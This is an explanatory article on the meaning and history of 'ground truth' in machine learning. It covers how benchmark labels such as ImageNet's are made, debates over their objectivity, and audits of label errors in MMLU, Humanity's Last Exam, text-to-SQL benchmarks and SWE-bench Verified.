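# Grounding in machine learning: what "ground truth" means and why labels and sensory experience are contested

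## What does "ground truth" mean?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of reference answers that people use to train or score a model. The phrase comes from interpreting aerial and satellite images, where it meant what somebody observed by visiting the place shown. In machine learning, the answers usually come from people who looked at the data, or from instruments, records or other models, and they can be wrong. Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter, what the reference answer should be when competent people disagree, and whether AI systems would do better to learn from their own experience of the world.

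Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and wants a program that tells cats from dogs. A person, the annotator, looks at each photograph and types "cat" or "dog". The typed word is the label, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example. The developer puts 800 of the labelled photographs into a training set and keeps the other 200 out of training as a test set. In the training process, called supervised learning, the model guesses a label for each of the 800 photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the guesses closer to the annotator's labels. The developer then runs the model on the test set and calculates its accuracy, the share of guesses that match the labels. If 180 of the 200 guesses match, the accuracy is 90%.

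That calculation counts how often the model agrees with the annotator, whether or not the annotator was right. If the annotator got 10 of the 200 labels wrong, a model that identified every animal correctly would score 95%. The model with 180 matches scores 90%, but it might have identified anywhere from 170 to 190 animals correctly, depending on how often its mistakes match the annotator's.

If the developer publishes the 200 photographs and their labels so that other people can compare models on them, the set becomes a benchmark. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" the field depends on. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt says benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s and became popular in the late 1980s. Some are now very large,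 such as MMLU, a test for language models with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Hardt also reports that in the 2010s image models tended to keep their ranking from one dataset to another, but not their accuracy, even when the datasets were similar. So the 90% measures how well the model does on these particular labelled photographs, not how well it recognises cats in general.

Standard definitions of ground truth differ on whether the term means what is actually the case or the label recorded for it. Google's entry defines it as "Reality" and then "The thing that actually happened." Its example is a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, where the ground truth is whether the student did. The international standard ISO/IEC *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines ground truth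 as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, with a note that the term does not imply that this value matches the real world.

If an annotator labels a photograph of a dog "cat", its ground truth is "dog" under the opening line of Google's entry and "cat" under the ISO/IEC definition. Google later concedes most of the point by questioning whether the university's graduation records are flawless, whether two barometers have the same calibration and whether human raters all judge in the same way. The ISO/IEC definition is less inspiring, but it describes what the software compares the model's guesses with.

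### From the field to the file

*On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) cites the Oxford English Dictionary, whose earliest example of "ground truth" in the general sense of a fundamental truth comes from a poem of 1833. The technical sense belongs to remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. For example, an analyst thinks a patch in an image is wheat, and someone goes to the field to check.

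This usage goes back at least to January 1964. Woodhouse found the phrase in CIA documents on aerial reconnaissance from January and February of that year. The dictionary's first remote-sensing example is from conference proceedings published in 1965, and some accounts mistakenly start with a NASA text of 1972. One of the CIA documents defines the phrase in a footnote, as if readers might not know it, but another, five weeks older, uses it without explanation. A third lists what observers on the ground should bring back, including hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, airport logs and an analysis of all exposed materials in each target area. Woodhouse thinks a military origin is most likely but could not find the first use.

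Objections to the term "ground truth" are nearly as old as the term. The NASA text reproduces a talk from the end of 1971, *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (Hoffer, 1971), in which Hoffer told a United Nations panel in Brazil that the term had "fallen into disfavor". People made errors in the field, so the "truth" was sometimes false. There were often so many variables that one could wonder what the truth of the situation was. Some of the data also came from low-altitude photographs or water temperatures, which are hardly "ground". Hoffer preferred the term "surface observations". The timing of these observations mattered too. In Hoffer's group at Purdue University, a two-hour gap between the reading at the water's surface and the flight overhead was critical.

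The term then entered machine learning, at least in part, through the automatic classification of satellite images. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978) is a NASA manual for people who wanted a computer to sort Landsat images into types of land cover. Field observations were still used to check an interpretation, but they now also supplied the examples from which the computer built its classes. According to *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture* (Tollmann, 2024), the manual recommends at least three training sites for each type of land cover and warns that a site that seems uniform to a person may be less uniform in the scanner's data.

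This is essentially the procedure used for the 1,000 photographs, except that Joyce's observers had stood in the field, while the annotator of the cat photographs sees only the same pixels that the model gets. The check no longer includes the independent, closer look that gave the phrase "ground truth" its authority. Tollmann remarks that "ground" became a metaphor in machine learning because the check no longer goes back to the earth's surface, and Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2021) describe a similar shift from the physical ground to the surface of images.

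### Woodhouse's case against the term

Woodhouse, who maps forests by radar, would like remote sensing to drop the term "ground truth" and hopes other fields will follow. Woodhouse starts from a principle of measurement theory, that no measurement gives a quantity's true value without uncertainty. In practice, people use an accepted reference value, which comes from a method they trust more than the one under test, and "ground truth" is a colloquial name for this value. The term causes harm when the trusted method is not the better one for the purpose.

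Woodhouse's best example comes from Greenland, where Ryan and colleagues compared satellite readings of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, with readings from weather stations on the ice. A station's sensor measured at most 346 square metres, while a satellite pixel covered about 214,000, and the ice varied across it. As a result, the stations overstated the albedo of the whole pixel by up to 10%. They measured their own small patches accurately, but climate models need the albedo of the larger area. Because researchers regarded the stations as ground truth, they had often blamed the satellite for the discrepancy and lost confidence in good data.

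A ground measurement sometimes has no single correct value. Foresters define "canopy height" in at least seven ways, and the results for the same stand of trees can differ by several metres. The radar measures a different quantity, which has only one definition, yet people tend to call the radar wrong when its results differ from the ground measurements.

It is unclear how much the term itself is to blame for this. Someone who called the weather station a "reference measurement", one of the replacements Woodhouse suggests, could still have forgotten about the size of the pixel. Woodhouse replies that language shapes how students learn to think about a measurement, which is plausible, but the article doesn't test it. The Greenland example is strong evidence against assuming that the reference is right, but weaker evidence that a new name would stop people from assuming it.

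Woodhouse allows one exception, the case closest to machine learning: the term is legitimate when the thing being measured is membership of a clear-cut class. For example, a person standing in a field can tell whether the crop is wheat. Even so, *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) warns that researchers usually assume their reference classes are perfect, that they rarely are, and that the errors can make a classifier's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" seem similar to "wheat" and "barley". Many other machine-learning labels are also single names chosen from a short list, but that format alone does little to guarantee that the classes are clear-cut. Woodhouse contrasts clear-cut classes with forest and woodland, where a label draws an arbitrary line through something continuous. Labelling an online comment "toxic"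 is probably closer to that case than to identifying wheat.

The campaign has had little visible success. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with "ground truth" in their title, abstract or keywords, compared with more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering.

### What people mean by it now

After speaking with experts and reviewing recent papers, Offenhuber (2025) reports in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* that many machine-learning researchers would also drop the term. Offenhuber distinguishes three uses among those who keep it.

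Some people use "ground truth" to mean the best available check against the world. Hoffer's surface observations are ground truth in this sense, and so would be a vet's record for every animal in the 1,000 photographs. The check need not be perfect, and people can disagree about what makes it good. Offenhuber notes that in medicine, computer scientists tend to look for accuracy and completeness in a ground truth, while physicians care more about whether it is trustworthy and meaningful.

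Others use "ground truth" to mean whatever answers the labellers gave, which the model is meant to match. Offenhuber mentions a French start-up whose labels came from a contractor in Madagascar, and datasets labelled by another model. With synthetic data, which a program generates instead of recording, there may be nothing outside the dataset to check the labels against. For example, researchers have used artificially generated scans to train systems to detect rare brain tumours. These scans don't come from patients, so their usefulness depends on how well the trained system recognises tumours in real scans.

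The remaining use treats disagreement among annotators as useful information. If five annotators look at a blurred photograph and three type "cat" while two type "dog", the usual practice is to store "cat" as the gold label, the single answer that the dataset treats as correct. Researchers of this school would keep the split because they think it carries information about the photograph. Offenhuber quotes work by Peterson and colleagues, who argue that a network that confuses a dog with a cat may well generalise better than one that confuses it with a truck, a difference that a plain count of errors doesn't show. Uma and colleagues, whom Offenhuber also cites, caution that keeping the disagreement may only move the difficulty from the data to the evaluation, since people must still agree on how to score a model without a gold label.

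What counts as a mistake depends on which of these uses is chosen. If ground truth is the vet's record, the label "cat" on a picture of a dog is an error. If ground truth is whatever the labellers said, the same label is correct by definition, and a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong. If the dataset keeps the labellers' disagreement, there may be no single correct answer. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and hold that people construct every ground truth, including instrument readings.

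### Two other kinds of grounding

People also use "grounding" an AI system in senses that don't involve reference answers, and the different meanings are easy to confuse.

One of them concerns symbol grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about, such as between the word "cat" and cats. Accuracy does not establish whether a system has this connection, because the program in the example could match all 200 test labels by outputting only a 0 or a 1, and the developer could add the words afterwards. Philosophers have long disputed whether a system needs senses before its words can mean anything.

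The other meaning concerns rewards in reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a label for each example. The system takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Over many games, training favours the moves that tend to end in wins, without anyone marking the correct move in each position.

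The reward can also come from people's opinions. To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers have annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and its prediction serves as the chatbot's reward. Training therefore depends on annotators again, and it matters who they are. Högberg and colleagues cite the developers who trained a version of GPT-3 with 40 contractors and warned that this group did not represent the people the system would affect.

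David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, want more of the reward to come from what happens after an action, and they call such a reward grounded. For example, a cat flap could have a camera on the outside and a chip reader on the inside, and receive a reward of 1 whenever the household's own cat comes in and minus 1 whenever the neighbour's does. Over some weeks, it could become quite good at admitting only the household's cat, even though no annotator had labelled a picture and the word "cat" appeared nowhere in the system. The reward would still depend on a chip reader that can misread and on somebody's decision that the neighbour's cat should stay out.

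How closely do the labels in real datasets match the reality people take them to record? Where the match is poor, can a system that learns from experience do better, or do its sensors and the choice of what to reward create the same problem?

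## How do machine-learning papers make their ground truth?

To turn a question into a reference dataset, researchers define a task, choose what to observe, fix a list of categories, write instructions, and find people or machines to assign the categories. They merge the answers into one label per item and often throw out the items that caused trouble. The order varies, and a team may go back several steps if the labels are poor. Each decision affects what a later accuracy score means.

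### ImageNet, from word list to answer key

ImageNet, the best-known image dataset of the past two decades, took its categories from WordNet, an existing database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. "Husky", for example, comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts. The people who compiled WordNet had therefore chosen most of ImageNet's categories before anyone collected the pictures.

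The pictures came from image search engines, so the dataset could contain only what people had photographed and put online. Deng and colleagues searched for each concept's synonyms, added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about 10% of such search results show the right thing, so they collected more than 10,000 candidate images per concept.

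To sort the candidates, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a set of pictures with the concept's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing. The instructions encouraged workers to include pictures where it was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Workers accepted or rejected a given name rather than choosing one themselves, so a photograph of a dog on a sofa could enter the dataset as "sofa" without any mistake by the worker.

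Workers disagreed, especially about narrow categories. When six of them looked for Burmese cats in three photographs, they were unanimous about one, split four to two on another and three to three on the last. Deng and colleagues therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample of pictures for each concept, and used the results to estimate how likely a picture with a given tally was to show that concept. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the estimate reached a set threshold. For some concepts, no picture won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that those concepts are hard to illustrate with pictures.

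A separate group of people checked a sample of the finished categories and judged 99.7% of the pictures correctly labeled. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, later found 5 errors in 1,500 test images, the same rate. A label can pass this kind of check if the named object is somewhere in the picture, even if another name would suit the picture better.

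The 1,500 images came from the annual competition that made ImageNet famous, which ran from 2010 to 2017 and used only part of the database. By August 2014, the full database had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, while the competition's main task used 1,000 categories. A model "trained on ImageNet" has usually been trained on the competition's 2012 data, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). That year, a neural network built by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat all the other entries by a wide margin.

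The 1,000 categories changed between competitions. The organisers first drew them at random from the database and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011, when they added a task that required a box around each object, they changed 321 categories, dropping ones such as "New Zealand beach", which has no clear edges. In 2012 they replaced 90 more with breeds of dog to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Only 639 categories appeared in all of the first five competitions. For another task, they replaced "potted plant", a category in an older benchmark, with "flower pot", because annotators had found it hard to label potted plants consistently. The list of categories therefore depended partly on what the organisers wanted to test and partly on what paid annotators could label consistently.

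Each picture in the main task also has exactly one correct label, even if it shows other things. To make this less strict, the organisers let a program submit a list of guesses and counted only the one that best matched the label.

### "We get the algorithms of our ground truths"

Throwing out difficult items can change the task. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes a case from saliency detection, in which a program has to find the part of a picture that first attracts attention. Jaton spent two years in a European image-processing laboratory, following three researchers who were building a new reference dataset for this problem. The field had long lacked one. In 1998, Itti and colleagues tested the first such program on ordinary photographs and wrote that the program was hard to evaluate objectively because observers may disagree about what is most salient.

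Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in 2007 by narrowing the question. Their program would look for the one object that first attracts attention, and they would use only pictures that had one. They collected 130,099 images and selected by hand 20,840 that seemed to contain a single salient object. Three people then drew a rectangle around that object in each picture. The researchers kept the pictures in which the three rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common, about 13,000 in all. Nine more people drew rectangles on a random 5,000 of these, and the average of their rectangles for each picture became the reference answer.

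By then about 90% of the original pictures had been removed, most of them because they didn't fit the new definition. A program that did well on the rest might still fail on a photograph of a crowded street. But Liu and colleagues could now compare their program with two rival ones on ordinary photographs, which nobody had been able to do before.

Jaton concludes that, to a certain extent, "we get the algorithms of our ground truths". Computer scientists usually think of an algorithm as the solution to a given problem. Jaton proposes also seeing it as a way of retrieving answers that people have already chosen. Since the training set and the test set come from the same labelled data, the labels define both what the algorithm should output and how it is scored. *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) extends the argument to machine learning in general, where reference datasets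 define what a system has to learn.

The slogan is right that labels set the target, but it overstates how much they determine the method. All the entrants in the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same labels, yet one team's network did far better than the others. Hardt also observed that image models tended to keep their ranking from one dataset to another, which suggests that the same model would often have won with different labels. The saliency case is different because Liu and colleagues' labels changed what the programs were supposed to find.

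### Who or what supplies the labels

Data from instruments depends on people's decisions about which instrument to use, where to put it and how much detail to keep, even though it seems to record the world without interpretation. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, give the example of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. In the 1990s its makers shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers were slow. Researchers have since trained thousands of programs that can read only the small versions, not the sharper original scans from 1992.

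Experts can supply labels that lay people can't. In one project, neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices. But two radiologists may read the same scan differently, and one radiologist may read it differently on two different days. DiaRetDB1, a database of eye images for detecting diabetic damage to the retina, records some of this uncertainty. *Constructing Benchmark Databases and Protocols for Medical Image Analysis* describes how it keeps four independent sets of expert markings, each with the expert's own confidence (100%, above 50% or below 50%).

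Crowdworkers are useful when a task needs a great many labels but only everyday knowledge. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped label ImageNet. The project assumed that they would all understand the pictures in the same way, which Högberg and colleagues doubt because the workers' backgrounds were so varied. This doubt seems more serious for categories that depend on custom or taste than for dog breeds such as the whippet.

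Existing records, such as hospital files, are cheap, and the professionals who made them had their own reasons to get them right. But those reasons usually had nothing to do with training a model, and two hospitals may use the same diagnosis somewhat differently.

Labels in simulated data are certain because the people who made the data chose the answers. In one study, researchers inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans and tested how well people and neural networks found them. The researchers knew exactly where they had put every nodule, but, as with the artificial brain scans, they didn't know whether success would carry over to real patients.

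Researchers use labels made by other AI models mainly because models can produce so many of them. Offenhuber notes that datasets labelled in this way are often too large for anyone to verify in detail, and that people may accept a model's labels as reliable largely because a company such as Google backs them. If the labelling model gets an item wrong, a new model that gets it right is marked wrong, just as it would be if a human annotator had made the mistake. People could check a sample by hand to estimate how often this happens, but then the human labels are the ground truth again. Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing human and machine labels without assuming that either is better.

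### How much of this do papers report?

Two audits have measured how much researchers disclose about their labels. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined 164 papers, nearly all of which trained a program to classify Twitter posts. In 74 of them, the researchers had collected new labels from people. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) examined 200 papers drawn at random from 25,883 published between 2013 and 2018 in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. Of these, 141 presented a new classifier. Among the 141, 58 only reused human labels that others had collected, and 38 relied on automatic labels, such as those from a script that marks a patient as having high blood pressure whenever a reading passes a threshold. The other 45 had at least some new human labels.

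| Information in the paper | Twitter papers (74) | Papers across disciplines (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | 56 (76%) | 26 (58%) |
| Instructions with definitions or examples | 32 (43%) | 21 (47%) |
| Any details of how labellers were trained | 11 (15%) | 7 (16%) |
| More than one person labelled the same items | 37 (50%) | 6 (13%) |
| A link to the labelled data | 8 (11%) | 5 (11%) |

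The row about several people labelling the same items matters most, because without such overlap nobody can measure how often annotators disagree. Among the papers with overlap, 26 of the 37 Twitter papers reported a measure of agreement, but only 3 of the 6 in the broader sample did. One possible reason overlap was so much more common in the Twitter papers is that many of them dealt with language, and linguists have long had standards for this kind of work, but 45 papers are too few to confirm this.

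Information about pay was even harder to find. Eleven of the Twitter papers used crowdworkers, and none gave any information about their pay. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes large-scale labelling as "ghost work", Gray and Suri's term for this largely unseen labour.

Researchers may have carried out a step that their paper doesn't mention, since conference papers are short and reviewers may ask for other material. Geiger and colleagues found some papers on land use that described an established classification scheme in excellent detail but did not identify who had applied it to the aerial photographs. Without such details, readers still can't judge the labels. For about two thirds of the 45 papers, Geiger and colleagues could answer fewer than half of their questions about the labelling.

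The audits were labelling projects themselves, and their results are a good argument for having more than one person label each item. In the sequel, at least four students read each paper independently. Before discussion, they all gave the same answer to a question only 48% of the time on average. Usually one of them had missed a passage that another had found, and they agreed after discussing it. If a single student had read each paper, many of those misses would have gone into the data. Yet 8 of the 45 papers reported using one labeller per item, and many of the 31 that gave no information about this probably did too.

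One remedy is the "datasheet for datasets", which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It accompanies a dataset and answers standard questions about the dataset's purpose, how people collected it and which uses it suits. Geiger and colleagues support such documents but worry that researchers will treat them as a checklist. They suggest asking whether a reader with enough money and similar annotators could repeat the labelling. ImageNet's documentation would probably fail this test. According to Högberg and colleagues, it doesn't explain enough about the sources, categories and labellers for others to judge whether the dataset suits their needs. They would also like datasheets to cover how other choices could have changed the results.

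A datasheet can't recover information that the makers of a dataset have deleted. One popular benchmark lists the physical characteristics of mushrooms and labels each as edible or poisonous, based on an Audubon Society field guide. Its maker labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous", which is sensible for deciding what to eat. But the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms these were, though keeping the original column would have taken little effort. Researchers therefore can't test whether their results would change if they used the three original categories.

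### Does "constructed" mean "not objective"?

Högberg and colleagues argue that the mushroom dataset is typical. Somebody always decides where and when to observe, which features to record, who defines the categories and who applies them, and different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. Few people who have built a dataset would deny this. The conclusion that the process is "contingent, and therefore subjective" is more controversial.

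Barrett and colleagues trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, to help choose a landing site for a rover, and it reached an accuracy of 74%. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, trained a new model and got 92%. Högberg and colleagues hold that nobody can tell which ground truth is right without knowing what it is for.

They are right that the use matters. At least part of the improvement from 74% to 92% presumably comes from merging classes, because confusing two types of terrain that are now in the same class no longer counts as an error. If one of the broad classes included both ground that a rover can cross and ground where it would get stuck, mission planners might be better off with the model that scored 74%.

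Both sets of labels can still be objective. The same patch of ground can be correctly labelled "rippled sand" in a detailed scheme and "sand" in a broad one. Two labels conflict only if they are different answers to the same question. Similarly, people chose where to put zero on the Celsius scale, but today's temperature isn't a matter of opinion. A realist would say that the world determines what belongs in the categories people choose.

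Another of Högberg and colleagues' examples supports this reply. Daubar and colleagues catalogued fresh impact craters on Mars and counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before it appeared and one from after. Högberg and colleagues comment that some "genuinely fresh" craters were probably labelled "not fresh" as a result. The comment makes sense only if the craters have real ages, whatever the catalogue lists. Even a defence of the labels based on the catalogue's definition would depend on a matter of fact, namely whether an earlier image exists. Similarly, the label "poisonous" is wrong for a harmless mushroom if it means toxic, but right if it means "don't eat this on present knowledge".

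Högberg and colleagues answer several objections, including the view that datasets are not constructed because they are the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that a different choice at any step would have led to a different dataset. This shows that the dataset was constructed, but a realist can accept that and still hold that its labels are true. They also reject treating experts as oracles or neutral sensors, because experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. Such disagreement is a good reason not to trust a single radiologist, but whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on what radiologists judge.

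Högberg and colleagues respond more convincingly to the suggestion that more data would solve the problem. They say more data might improve a model's performance in new settings, but people would have to make choices about that data too. Some readers may also complain that this documentation is too much work. They concede that it takes effort but insist that it is necessary.

The realist reply is weaker where the category depends on people's reactions. An object is the most salient one in a picture only because of how people respond to it. Liu and colleagues' rectangles may accurately record what nine people drew, but other people with other instructions might have drawn something else without making a mistake. Whether a ground truth is objective therefore depends on what its categories refer to.

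Whichever side of this dispute is right, the paper's most useful recommendation is to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet in 2019. They found that sampling pictures differently from the same source could change a model's accuracy by a large amount. Shimron and colleagues found a more serious problem in public collections of MRI scans. Undocumented processing had made the task artificially easy, and the model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected data. A second dataset is expensive to build, and a good datasheet might have exposed the MRI problem for much less money.

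## How often are labels wrong, and what does it change?

A label error is a label that is wrong by the dataset's own definitions, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. When competent people disagree, as they might about whether a comment is toxic, there may be no error. A few percent of the labels in the standard test sets of the 2010s were wrong. Auditors have found faults in about half of the items in some newer benchmarks with harder questions.

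### Ten familiar test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. One of them had 50 million drawings, so they used a model to pick out suspicious labels. For each item, a model that hadn't trained on that item gave a probability for every possible label. If a photograph is labelled "dog" and the model gives 5% to "dog" and 90% to "cat", the label is probably wrong. Their method, confident learning, also estimates how many labels in the dataset are wrong, and they flagged that many items, starting with those where the probability of another label most exceeded that of the given label.

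Five crowdworkers then looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. For each item, they said whether it showed the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, the item counted as an error. On average, 51% of the flagged items were errors, which put the average error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3% or more. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the drawings of QuickDraw.

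For ImageNet the rate was 5.8%, far above the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues found in 2014. Part of the difference comes from what counts as an error. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, 597 were pictures in which most workers saw both the recorded object and the one the model suggested. A picture of a dog on a sofa, labelled "sofa", would be in this group, although ImageNet's rules allow that label. For another 598, the workers had no majority view. The remaining 1,721, or 3.4% of the images, are errors in the strict sense.

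The model also missed errors. When experts checked a sample of ImageNet pictures that it had not flagged, spending over a minute on each, they judged 16% of the labels wrong. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that the true rate is closer to 20%. But more than half of these errors were again pictures that showed both things, and without such pictures the same figures give roughly 9%. So estimates of ImageNet's error rate range from 0.3% to 20%, depending on how carefully people look and whether they count a second object as a mistake.

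### What wrong labels do to a score

As with the 200 test photographs of cats and dogs, a perfect model scores only 95% if 5% of the reference answers are wrong. A model that has learned to reproduce the errors scores 100% and ranks above the perfect model, although only 95% of its answers are correct. Any score above 95% on such a test means that the model matched some wrong reference answers, either by luck or because it had learned them.

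The same label errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the questions are open-ended, so a mistaken model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right 80% of the time makes 190 real mistakes on the 950 correctly labeled questions. It is also marked wrong on the other 50, although it answered 40 of them correctly. So 40 of its 240 apparent failures, or one in six, are correct answers. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only 19 real mistakes on the correctly labeled questions, but it is still marked wrong on the other 50, 49 of which it answered correctly. So 49 of its 69 apparent failures, or 71%, are correct answers.

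*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports on 152 apparent failures from three physics benchmarks built from public sources. Expert auditors attributed only four to the model and the rest to faults in the benchmark or the grading. On two of the three benchmarks, the rule-based program that compared the model's answer with the reference caused most of the apparent failures. After the auditors excluded flawed questions and repaired the grading, average scores rose by 46 percentage points, to between 85% and 95%. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the audit started from apparent failures and so couldn't find wrong answers that matched wrong references.

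Wrong labels can lower every model's score without changing their ranking. If the test is a choice between "cat" and "dog" and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected score of 0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*). The second term covers the cases where the model and the annotator made the same mistake. A model that is right 80% of the time would be expected to score 77%, and one that is right 90% of the time would be expected to score 86%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to nine.

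When Northcutt and colleagues removed the label errors from ImageNet and compared 34 models, the ranking hardly changed. It changed a lot when they used only the 1,428 mislabelled pictures for which workers had agreed on a new label. On these pictures, NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models had learned the dataset's typical errors. In their simulation, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled pictures of this kind made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

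The method used to find the errors may explain part of this reversal. ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious pictures, and the corrected labels were the ones it suggested and the workers accepted. A closely related network such as ResNet-18 would naturally do well on labels selected this way. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, another image dataset, where VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19. But a VGG network had flagged the errors there, so the selection method may explain part of that result too.

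### Harder questions, more errors

Error rates tend to be higher where a reference answer takes expertise to write. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions, or about 900, are faulty. Some are unclear or have several right answers, and others have the wrong answer marked as correct. In one formal logic question, one formula is marked correct and another incorrect, although they differ only in a redundant pair of brackets.

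The faults were concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and about a third of the sample had a wrong recorded answer. Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models on this subject. When they counted only the sound questions, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 57% to 93%, and it moved from eighth place to a four-way tie for first.

Humanity's Last Exam is a newer test, with 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 of them as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions needed only a better worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so fewer than three quarters of the answers were wrong. On the questions where they corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Over the whole test, the models they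 tried gained about 7 to 10 points.

Very hard tests are likely to contain some questions with wrong reference answers. Such questions look difficult because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. Test makers who look for questions that current models can't answer will therefore collect some of them by accident.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two leading benchmarks for text-to-SQL, the task of turning an English question into a database query. An AI agent tested each reference query step by step against the database and wrote a report, and people who know SQL then decided whether the example was faulty. Jin and Zhu found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, and in 76 of the 121 examples (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries are public.

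Some of the mistakes are simple. One query swaps latitude and longitude, and another counts kindergarten pupils when the question asks about grades 1 to 12. The totals also include questions that were only ambiguous. If we exclude every example marked as ambiguous, even those with another fault, the error rates are still at least 37% and 48%.

Jin and Zhu then checked a random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and ran 16 systems on the old and new versions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader fell to seventh. The rank correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

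With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two systems could be chance. But before the corrections, the systems' ranking on the sample had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full set of 1,534 questions, so the sample was reasonably representative. The correctors also reworded 19 of the questions, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change came from correcting the answers alone. They did find 12 examples where they had changed only the reference query and CHESS went from being marked wrong to being marked right. In 11 of these, CHESS's original query was already correct.

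*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas and judged about 42% of the formulas in each to be wrong. It found no errors in 213 other formulas that instructors had validated with software, which suggests that the auditors were not simply finding errors wherever they looked. Correcting the two faulty datasets raised the measured accuracy of three models by 11 to 23 points, and the strongest model gained most, as expected from the arithmetic.

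### When the reference answer is a set of tests

For programming tasks, the reference is often a set of automated tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and changes the code, and tests the model hasn't seen then check the result. Some check that the rest of the software still works. Others check that the bug is gone, but these are based on the original programmer's fix, so they can reject a correct fix that differs from it in an unimportant way.

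OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to avoid flawed tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company re-examined 138 of those tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the bug report describes one bug but the tests cover three.

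The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning drew it from a later version of the software. A pass on such tasks is better evidence that the model has memorized the project than that it can program.

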